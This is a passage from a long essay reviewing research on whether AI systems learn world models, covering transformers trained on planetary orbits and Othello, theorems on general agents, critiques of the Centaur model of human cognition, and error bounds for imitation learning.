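Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that learned to predict the motion of planets, as Kepler did, would also learn the laws Newton found behind it. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

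In solar systems the model had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further, or fine-tuned it, to output the force on each planet. For our own solar system they gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predictions for new ones. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

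F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which does not depend on distance at all.

These results show that the network's predictions followed no simple law consistently. They don't show that the network contains a law with a double cosine, because the search has to return some formula. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that estimated each force from the two most similar examples. The search then found Newton's law in all five samples. The examples were therefore informative enough for a learner that represented the solar system in Newton's terms.

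A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, and nobody can calculate a force without the mass, so the test might seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues largely dealt with this problem by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which is enough to determine the effect of the masses. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motions do reveal the masses, and that network did no better.

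### The inductive bias probe

Calculating forces is only one use of Newton's laws, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn one pattern rather than another when both fit the data. If a network has a world model, it should tend to learn patterns that depend on the state of that world.

They also applied the probe to a simpler world, a row of five positions. A walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. The walks "right, right, left" and "stay, stay, right" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe then works as follows:

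1. Assign each position a 0 or a 1 at random.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 walks, each labelled with the digit of its final position.
3. Ask the network to label other walks.
4. Repeat with new random digits, starting from the original network each time, until there are 100 fine-tuned networks.

If the network represents walks by where they end, it should nearly always give the same label to two walks that end at the same position, and often give different labels to walks that end at different positions. The probe scores the network on both, because a network that labeled every walk 0 would do perfectly on the first and one that labeled walks erratically could do well on the second. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

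The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68 on the five positions, although all of its top predictions for the walker's next move had been legal. Four other kinds of network did better, but their scores also tended to fall as the researchers added positions. In the orbit version, the labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The fine-tuned networks often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

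The results for Othello seem to contradict the earlier studies. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time, but it scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe. Vafa and colleagues found that the transformer tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When they fine-tuned another kind of network to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still drew a board with the right legal moves, so it had learned as much about the board as its training task required.

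The two kinds of study measure different things, though. Li and Nanda showed that a network contains information about the board and uses it to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues showed that the network doesn't reliably use the board when it learns a new task from a few examples. Pretraining on games still helped their transformer learn to say which colour had more discs. After fine-tuning, it was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the same network without the pretraining. The network seems to have learned a partial model of the board.

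### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure with orbits on how the first network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The encoding didn't indicate that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and the network had only partly learned this by the end of training. It therefore couldn't measure distance accurately, which it needed to do to learn a law that depends on distance.

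Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the network would learn to tolerate its own small errors. Its predictions improved, but what it represented depended on how many past positions it was given. The table shows how accurately a linear probe could recover the force and the shape of the orbit from the network's activations, where 1 is perfect.

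| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's laws explain the first row. If x is a planet's position and Δt is a short interval, then

xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + (Δt)² · A(xₜ),

where A is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. A network that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse to them, so it has to calculate something equivalent to A. With a hundred positions it can fit the ellipse and continue the curve.

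The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, because an error in one position matters less when the ellipse is fitted to a hundred. This is awkward for people who think accurate prediction produces a model of the world. Training favours whatever predicts the record best, and for undisturbed orbits that was Kepler's model. An ellipse correctly describes those orbits, but it can't be used to predict where the planet would go if a passing star pulled on it. The record contained no such events, so learning to predict them would not have improved the network's performance in training.

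The remedy also has limits. Every star in these simulations had the same mass. If the masses varied, as they did in Vafa and colleagues' work, two positions would not be enough to work out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues also examined what the activations contain, but did not show that their network would pass the inductive bias probe.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

A model that predicts how planets move does not have to act. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned the dynamics of its environment, however it was trained.

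The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent sees the state, receives a goal and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success only has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

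The proof works by offering the agent bets. Say a stiff door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The agent must push it ten times, and succeeds if it correctly predicts whether the door will open "at most r" or "more than r" times. Its first action shows its choice. For r = 2, "more than" is the better bet, with a 62 per cent chance of being right. For r = 3, "at most" is better, with a 65 per cent chance. A good agent therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" when r rises from 2 to 3. Anyone who sees the switch can infer that the door opens on about 26 to 36 per cent of pushes, and the range narrows if the agent must push more times.

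A worse agent gives a less precise answer. If it only has to achieve half the best possible chance, it could bet either way for r = 2 or r = 3. But it would still have to bet on "more than" for r = 1 and "at most" for r = 4, where the odds are about 85 to 15.

The same method works for every action in every state, so the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of all the dynamics. Its error is at most

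|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door and an agent with δ = 0.2, the limit is 0.24 for goals of depth 10, 0.07 for depth 100 and 0.02 for depth 1,000. Even an agent that had only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on goals up to depth 1,000 would have to know the probability to within about 0.06.

Depth matters because an agent that cares only about the next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

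They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

### Chance, hidden states and uneven ability

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. The theorem applies to a random agent only if its δ is below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin before each bet would always achieve at least half of the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about the door.

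Cifuentes also found that simpler bets are enough. The agent could bet either that the door will open on one push or that it will fail to open on several pushes in a row. Three failures have a probability of 0.34, which makes them a better bet than one opening, while four have a probability of 0.24, which makes them a worse one. The agent's choices in these two cases place the door's probability of opening between 0.276 and 0.318.

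The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds because the goals are about the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. The goals also have no time limit, so after its first bet the agent can wander at random until it reaches the door. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals were about what the agent observes and every state looked the same, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities.

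*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average, and shows what the agent must remember when it can't see everything. If two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that can't tell them apart must do badly after at least one of them. A good agent therefore has to distinguish them, but only if its tasks include such bets.

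Other work limits what the original theorem implies for real agents. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for an imperfect agent whose actions depend only on its goal and the current state, no bound on δ below 1 holds for goals of every depth. Small failures compound, so an agent that is 99 per cent as likely as the best agent to achieve each subgoal would be only 37 per cent as likely to achieve 100 of them in a row, and 0.004 per cent as likely to achieve 1,000. Lu and colleagues therefore test one piece of the dynamics at a time. Where the agent does well, they can show that its implied estimate is accurate, even if the agent does badly elsewhere. But their procedure checks the agent's bets against the true probability, which the tester must already know.

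### Why both results can be true

The theorem applies to agents that succeed at many goals, but the planet network only predicted one kind of sequence. Its data contained no actions, and nobody could give it a goal. It could achieve a very low loss without learning what a push would do to a planet, whereas an agent that had to move planets would fail without that knowledge.

The theorem supports premise (2) only if training has already succeeded. By the proof for premise (3), a perfect imitation of a person who could achieve many deep goals would achieve them as often as the person would, so it would satisfy the theorem's assumption and contain a world model. But the orbits example shows that accurate prediction of a narrow record doesn't guarantee a world model. Text is a much broader record, and Zhu points out that predicting it can teach a model what people do and the causes and consequences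 of their actions. For example, a model has to predict a consequence to continue "She dropped the glass and it" and a cause to continue "The glass was in pieces because". This makes a world model more likely to emerge from text than from orbits, though it doesn't prove that one will.

The theorem is also of little use to people who think the inner process matters, because it shows only that an outsider could work out the dynamics from the agent's choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that this leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents them internally. Block's table, extended to list the best action for every goal and history, would satisfy the theorem's conditions as well as a thinking machine would. The Othello experiments are better evidence about inner workings, because changing the internal representation changed the behaviour.

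Finally, the recovered model describes the environment, not a brain. A machine that could do everything the professor does in a laboratory would have to know how stones fall, but it would not have to simulate the professor's neurons. If its environment included other people, it would have to predict how they respond to its actions, which is still imitation in the sense used here. Whether models that predict human choices also capture how people think is a separate question.

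### A test for large models

Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of their experiment, with only five solar systems, on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other times were poor, but AI companies have since released much stronger models.

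*CivWorldBench* (2026) tests how well eleven newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, predict the effects of interventions in simulated worlds with several agents. It also examines whether a world model helps an agent make better decisions. These tests are much closer to what the theorem is about, but none of the eleven is a base model.

A decisive test would compare a large base model with a version of the same model after reinforcement learning. Both would read records from an invented world, with rules that no training text describes. Researchers would then offer them bets on what would follow from actions that the records don't contain. Nayebi proved that a bet at even odds reveals only whether a model rates an event as more likely than not, so the models should instead choose between each bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance at which a model switches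 to the lottery shows the probability it assigns to the event. The researchers could build a world model from these choices and check it against the true rules. They could also give the models goals that take many steps, and see whether the models succeed where the recovered world model is accurate and fail where it is not. As a control, they could give other copies of the models the same records with the outcomes shuffled.

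If the base model did well, learning to predict text would have been enough to give it the ability to model a new world. If only the version trained with reinforcement learning did well, that training would have supplied the ability, as Sutton would expect. If the model's weights were public, researchers could also look for the state of the invented world in its activations and edit it, as Li and others did with the Othello board. If one edit changed the model's predictions, bets and plans in the same way, all three would depend on the same representation.

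## Does predicting people's choices capture how they think?

A model might learn to predict people by learning to take the same mental steps. Training on behaviour would then turn an imitation into a simulation. Psychology experiments are a good way to test for this, because psychologists design them so that different ways of thinking lead to different choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known language model trained on such experiments.

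### Ten million choices

Binz and colleagues gathered data from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each person's session as text. In one common experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and the text records each choice and its payout. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to reduce its log loss on the participants' choices. The fine-tuning left Llama's original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the original total.

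The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments it was not trained on, and compared it with established cognitive models, such as formulas for how people weigh risks or learn from rewards. The table shows the average log loss on people's choices, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
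| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 0.64 to the choice a new participant made, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models. In the test with a new story, participants flew magic carpets instead of steering spaceships to distant planets. The training data included slot machine games with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three, and no logical reasoning.

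Centaur's lead over the cognitive models is less impressive than it looks. Psychologists normally fit such a model to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, but here one set of constants was used for everyone. Centaur could adapt to each participant by reading their earlier choices. In the game with three slot machines, the cognitive model also had to use constants from a game with two. The cognitive model's loss there was 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 that guessing would give.

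Harder tests, on new experiments, have had mixed results. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data. They started from base models, citing later work by Binz and others that found further training makes language models behave less like people. With enough added weights, even a model with 0.6 billion weights predicted new participants as well as Centaur. All fourteen beat the best model without this training on familiar experiments, but only three did so on eighteen new ones. The larger models did better on the new experiments, so a low loss on familiar ones is weak evidence of how well a model will predict people elsewhere.

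### The match with brain activity

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activations with brain scans of 94 people playing the magic carpet game or an abstract version of it. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear formula that predicted brain activity from Centaur's activations, then tested it on scans they had left out. The predictions were consistently better than those from Llama's activations, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. When they repeated the comparison with scans of people reading sentences, fine-tuning improved the correlation by only 0.007.

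A linear formula can pick up anything that the brain and the model both keep track of, such as whether the last choice was rewarded, but the two could use that information quite differently. Even networks trained directly on neural recordings can predict neural activity equally well while working differently inside. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues found in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) that language models with no training on the game could also match brain scans well. When given a description of the game, some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Centaur's match with brain activity is therefore weak evidence that it reaches its predictions the way people reach their decisions.

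### Does Centaur use the question?

People's choices form patterns that a model could exploit without understanding the task. Someone who has pressed the left key five times in a row may be likely to press it again, whatever is on the screen. Xie and Zhu (2025) suspected that Centaur relied on such patterns. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, they found that it still predicted well after they removed crucial information about the task.

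Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four of the tasks on which it did best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to choose J every time, or removed everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without instructions or with the order to choose J, and on two of them with only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions.

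The instruction to choose J is a poor test of a predictor. The text that followed still showed the participant often pressing other keys, so a sensible observer would soon realise that the participant was ignoring it. The result when Centaur was given only the choices is more worrying, because it could not have been following a task it could not see. But on every task, Centaur predicted best with the original text. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that the experiments had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the wider programme. Binz and colleagues did not respond to Live Science's questions about the experiments.

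Oh and Gobet designed a better test and applied it to their smaller models. In one experiment, a participant sees coloured shapes, sorts each into a category and learns the right answer. They kept the form of the sentences and all the participant's choices, but replaced the shapes and the right answers with generic words. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had learned, by Oh and Gobet's measure, and made their predictions worse than chance. The models' predictions also depended on the order of trials when earlier responses determined what came next, but not when the trials were independent.

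These models use the content of the question, and Centaur probably does too, since it had the same training. But a model can use all the information a person uses and still combine it differently.

### Forgetting and reacting

A simulation of human memory should forget when people do, even in situations it wasn't trained on, but the AI model Centaur does not. According to Kritik Bakis's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprint of a report in *Science*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and that it could be prompted to respond in one millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur lacks the most basic constraints on human thought.

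The memory result is strong evidence against simulation. A transformer can look back at the whole list of digits in its context window, whereas a person has to hold them in mind. The reaction time is harder to interpret, because Centaur only produces text and makes no physical movement. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur's speed depends on the computer, and that nothing in the model specifies how long a mental step should take. Binz and colleagues found that people tended to respond more slowly when Centaur was less certain what they would choose, but the researchers had to fit a separate formula to human data to predict the times.

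Bowers and colleagues criticise Centaur partly for how it responds to absurd instructions, while Liu and Ding criticise it for ignoring a false instruction. Both criticisms could be right, since a model may give more weight to an instruction when no recorded choices contradict it.

### Choosing without a person to follow

In most of these tests, Centaur predicts a person's next choice given that person's earlier choices. This can make a very poor model look good. Suppose someone plays two slot machines 100 times and switches once, shortly after the better machine stops paying. A rule that assigns probability 0.99 to the person repeating their last choice will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first, with an average log loss of only 0.06. But the rule doesn't use the payouts. If it generates its own choices and is playing the better machine when that machine stops paying, it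 has about a 60 per cent chance of staying there for all of the next 50 turns.

Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play a game like this by itself, with its own choices added to the text. One machine paid 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the odds swapped after fifty turns. Centaur predicted the recorded choices better than Llama did, but it adapted less well when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched machines. The recorded choices came from a standard formula for learning from reward, not from people, so the experiment is better evidence that a model can predict choices well without playing well than it is of how Centaur differs from humans.

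They used human data for the horizon task, in which a player has either one or six free choices between two machines. People explore more when they have six, because they have more time to use what they find out. Namazova and colleagues did not see this effect in Centaur's play. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people did and earned a similar score, 54.1 points compared with 52.8 for people. The two groups summarised the play differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

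In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, players have to discover a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur was much more likely than people to stick to an old rule, and also to abandon a rule that was still correct.

### Looking for the process in the choices

The way people do a task can distinguish them from machines better than their scores do. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and three general-purpose AI models. On 13 tasks, the machines' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the people's. The researchers then trained a program to tell people from machines using details such as how often a player repeated a choice that had just been rewarded. Given one person and one machine on these 13 tasks, the program would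 rate the person as more human 88 per cent of the time using these details, but only 55 per cent of the time from their scores alone.

Centaur accepts only text, so Rmus and colleagues could test it on just three of the tasks. On the details they measured, it differed from people by 0.44 standard deviations on average, while the general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, differed by 1.07 to 1.65. Training on human choices therefore seems to have made the pattern of Centaur's choices more human, as well as its individual predictions.

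But these details, like response times, are still behaviour. When Rmus and colleagues trained other models to match the details directly, the gap fell to 0.22 on the tasks used in training. On other tasks the gap was 0.66, slightly larger than the 0.62 for models trained only to copy individual choices. The models had apparently learned the details without learning whatever produces them in people. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company with an interest in showing that such differences last.

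Newell and Simon compared a program's steps with what a student said while thinking. They were looking for a closer match than any of these tests can establish. So far there is little sign that Centaur simulates how people think rather than just imitating what they do.

### Two clocks

Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur would not explain human thought even if it predicted every choice perfectly, because a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms and rule some possibilities out. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or long lists of words to be easier to remember than short ones. But a network like Centaur could learn to predict data from creatures whose memory worked this way as readily as data from people. Orr and colleagues therefore call Centaur a step towards a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition".

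Binz and colleagues found that, once trained, Centaur correctly predicted 64 per cent of people's moves in simple economic games, but only 35 per cent of the moves of an artificial player with matching statistics. Human observers had also found the artificial player harder to predict. So Centaur has learned expectations that suit people in particular. But it learned them from its training data, and Orr and colleagues are right that the same network could have learned different ones.

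Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur and the participants did not do quite the same experiments. In a go/no-go task, people press a key for one signal and hold back for another, which is hard because they may already have begun to move. Centaur reads a description of the task and has no movement to stop. Researchers could test whether people's choices change when they are given the text version, but Orr and colleagues say the Centaur team had not done so.

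The same dispute arose over language. In 2023 Steven Piantadosi claimed that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach, which holds that children can learn a language from so little speech only because they are born with constraints on possible grammars. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) replied with an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin. Two clocks look the same and always show the same time, but one is digital and the other is analogue. Someone who had opened only the digital clock would be wrong to conclude that the other worked in the same way. Likewise, a correct model of the mind should predict behaviour, but an incorrect one could too.

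The example shows that the inference is uncertain, but behaviour can still be evidence of mechanism. A clock that runs slow in hot weather and stops when someone tilts it probably has a pendulum. Kodner and colleagues use this kind of evidence themselves. Young children learning English make mistakes like "feeled" for "felt" in about 5 to 10 per cent of cases, but make the opposite mistake, such as "wang" for "winged", in only about 0.2 per cent. The neural networks that researchers had tested by 2023 did not reproduce this difference, even when they were very accurate overall, and this counted against them as models of how children learn.

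Cognitive scientists also disagree about how much prediction matters. Gary Lupyan told Zimmer (2025), in a *New York Times* article on Centaur, that the goal is understanding, not prediction. Popov (2023), however, argues that a theory of memory should convince us only when it can precisely predict what individual people will do in any new memory task. The two views are compatible, since a theory could fail either by explaining nothing or by predicting people's behavior incorrectly.

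Binz agreed with the critics that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, but told Zimmer he hoped it would serve as a benchmark for such theories. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), including Binz, concede that such models may use shortcuts and may fail in unfamiliar situations. They recommend using the models to suggest hypotheses, which researchers would then test on people. This position is much more defensible than that of the first draft of the Centaur paper, which, according to Orr and colleagues, presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition.

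### How a predictor can help to find a mechanism

Binz and colleagues gave an example of how an opaque model can lead to a theory that people can understand. In an experiment they reanalysed, participants chose between two products, each rated positive or negative by four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie.

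This rule fitted people's choices better than the three explanations in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

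Suppose the most reliable expert likes only product A, and the two least reliable experts like only product B. Counting positive ratings favours B by 2 to 1. A method that weights the experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 favours A by 1 to 0.375. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two methods. If counting gets 30 per cent of the weight, A scores 1 and B scores about 0.86, so A wins. The new rule is easy to understand and scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

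Centaur's role in this was to show which choices were predictable. When a theory fails to predict a choice, the theory may be wrong or the person may have chosen almost at random, and a better predictor helps distinguish the two. Oh and Gobet describe an earlier success with this approach, in which a network trained on about 13,000 risky choices revealed patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed. They add that their own models are reliable guides to predictability only in the kinds of experiment the models were trained on.

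Nobody had to look inside Centaur to find the new rule, so the example doesn't show that Centaur uses it. The example also doesn't prove that people use the rule, because different rules can predict the same choices. Jagadish and colleagues suggest using brain recordings to choose between such rules, since each rule implies something about what the brain should be tracking at each moment. An opaque predictor may also be unnecessary. Oh and Gobet cite GeCCo, a system that uses a language model to write theories as short computer programs and that predicted people's behavior as well as Centaur or better.

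Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, looks for more general lessons. AI systems as different as chatbots and game-playing programs learn largely by gradually correcting their errors. Rothschild argues that if these systems are useful models of human learning, people may learn in much the same way, even if nothing in the brain resembles a transformer.

Unlike Centaur, a working brain emulation would contain the right mechanism, but it could be as hard to understand as the original brain. Da Pelo and colleagues quote a 1945 remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. An explanation has to leave things out, so even a perfect simulation would only be a starting point for finding one.

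### Predicting a particular person

Centaur's only information about a new participant is the choices that person has made so far in the session. Jagadish and colleagues are adding information such as age, nationality and psychiatric questionnaire scores, so that a model could simulate, for example, a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits. Such a model would still simulate a type of person rather than an individual, and Jagadish and colleagues warn that it may drift towards the average.

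To judge a model of one person, researchers need to know how consistently that person answers. Suppose Ann answers a long list of yes-or-no questions twice, and each time gives her usual answer to a question with probability 0.9. Her two sets of answers will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, of the questions. A perfect imitation of Ann would vary as much as she does, so it would also agree with her 82 per cent of the time, while a predictor that always gave her usual answer would agree 90 per cent of the time. A copy of Ann should therefore agree with her as often as she agrees with herself, but a predictor can agree with her more often than that.

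A model that matched 75 per cent of Ann's answers would be 91 per cent as accurate as Ann herself. But if three-quarters of people give the same answer to each question, a model could do as well by always choosing the most popular answer, without any information about Ann. It has learned something about her only if it beats that score, and the clearest evidence would be correct predictions where she disagrees with the majority. Even then, it may have learned her opinions but not how she forms them. Under Popov's standard, the test would be to give Ann and the model a task that neither had seen.

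### Failing to think like a person

Matching human behavior and being intelligent are different goals, so evidence that a model fails at one isn't necessarily evidence that it fails at the other. The two are still related, because a model that can't do what people do can't be a good theory of how they do it, a point made in a contribution to Scott Aaronson's blog.

Centaur can recall 256 digits, most of which a person would forget. This is a serious fault in a theory of human memory, and it also makes Centaur an imperfect imitation of a person. But it isn't a fault if general intelligence is defined by capability, because remembering more digits is better performance. Even among people who prefer to define it by process, few would require a system to share this human limit.

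In some runs, Centaur stayed with a slot machine that had stopped paying out, and in the card test it stuck to an old rule. Most people would switch in both cases, and failing to switch is also bad play. These failures count against Centaur's general ability as well as its value as a theory, because noticing that the world has changed and acting accordingly is part of what people mean by intelligence, whatever process produces it.

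## What goes wrong when a predictor has to act

According to premise (3), a system that does what an intelligent agent would probably do is as capable as that agent. This is true of a perfect copy that has the same information as the agent. Real machines are imperfect copies and often have less information, so a machine can predict an expert well and still perform badly.

### The likeliest action and the typical one

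Suppose an agent faces the same choice ten times and picks A with probability 0.6 each time. A machine that always takes the most likely action will pick A all ten times. This is the most probable single sequence, but the agent produces it only 0.6 per cent of the time (0.6¹⁰). In about two-thirds of such runs, the agent picks A five, six or seven times. A machine that samples, drawing each action at random from the predicted probabilities, reproduces this variety.

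When a demonstrator's choices vary only because of error, a predictor does better by taking the most likely action than by sampling. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a demonstrator who plays five slot machines and knows which is best, but chooses it only 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The best machine pays out in 75 per cent of rounds and the others in 25 per cent. A predictor that also knows which machine is best, and samples from the demonstrator's choices, wins as often as the demonstrator, in 55 per cent of rounds (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). If it always takes the most likely action instead, it wins 75 per cent. This only works if the demonstrator chooses the right action more often than any particular wrong one. For example, if most clerks doing a sum forgot the same carry, the most likely digit would be wrong.

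Sampling is better when variety has a purpose, as in rock-paper-scissors, or when an unlikely action has to happen eventually. If a person who pauses before speaking has a 10 per cent chance of starting in any given second, a machine that samples will pause for about ten seconds on average, while one that always takes the most likely action will never speak.

But sampling also exposes a model's own inaccuracies. If a model wrongly gives unsuitable tokens a combined probability of 0.001 at every step, a text of 1,000 tokens will contain at least one of them about 63 per cent of the time, and the damage depends on how the model continues the text after it.

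### How one mistake leads to others

A policy trained on records of good driving has mostly seen the road from the middle of the lane. If it drifts towards the verge, it enters a situation that the records don't contain, where it may make a worse mistake. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get, in a bound that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate and try to improve on. Let ε be the policy's average error rate in the situations that the demonstrator meets. Over T steps, its expected cost J satisfies

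J(machine) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε,

where each step costs at most 1. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound is 10 extra mistakes. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be 0.1.

The square comes from the worst case. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps adds up to 0.1, and all of that risk could fall on the first step. The machine would then go wrong on the first step in one run out of ten. If it never recovered, it would make 100 mistakes in each of those runs, for an average of 10 per run, or 0.001 × 100². If the risk were instead the same at every step and the machine still never recovered, the average would be about 5.

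Most mistakes are less disastrous than that. If the demonstrator could take over after any mistake and limit the total penalty for it to u, the bound would be uTε, which is 0.5 when u is 5. But ε would then have to be the error rate in the situations that the machine's own actions lead to, and a low loss on the demonstrator's records is little evidence of a low error rate there.

### When log loss prevents the growth

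Many researchers concluded from Ross and Bagnell's bound that learning from records alone requires a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is often too pessimistic for policies trained with log loss. Suppose the learner has n recorded runs and chooses among N possible policies, and that the total reward for a run is between 0 and R. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the machine's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

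8R · ln(2N/δ) / n.

The number of steps, T, does not appear in the formula. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals T, and the shortfall grows linearly with the length of the task rather than quadratically.

The proof relies on the fact that the machine's run and the demonstrator's are identical until the machine first departs from what the demonstrator would do. The chance that it departs at some point is therefore the same whether one watches the machine act or checks its choices against the demonstrator's runs, and a departure can lose at most R. Log loss adds up over the run, so reducing it makes whole runs more probable, not just individual actions, which makes departures rare.

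Suppose the older analysis guarantees an error rate of 0.001 per step from a certain set of records. Over 100 steps, this gives the bound of 10 extra mistakes. Ignoring constant factors, the new analysis guarantees from the same records that the machine departs from the demonstrator in only one *run* in a thousand, which gives a bound of 0.1 extra mistakes. Ross and Bagnell's inequality is still correct, but ε is much smaller than people had assumed.

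The result requires one of the learner's available policies to match the demonstrator exactly, and the model should use the same weights at every step, as a transformer does. The quadratic growth can return if even the best available policy makes some mistakes. It can also return if the demonstrator's choices vary, as people's do, and in the worst case asking the demonstrator for help during training wouldn't prevent it. In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings needed a more complicated policy.

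Language models use log loss and share their weights across steps, so this is encouraging for premise (3). But it doesn't guarantee that the premise is true, because nobody knows how closely any transformer can match human writers.

### Actions on a continuous scale

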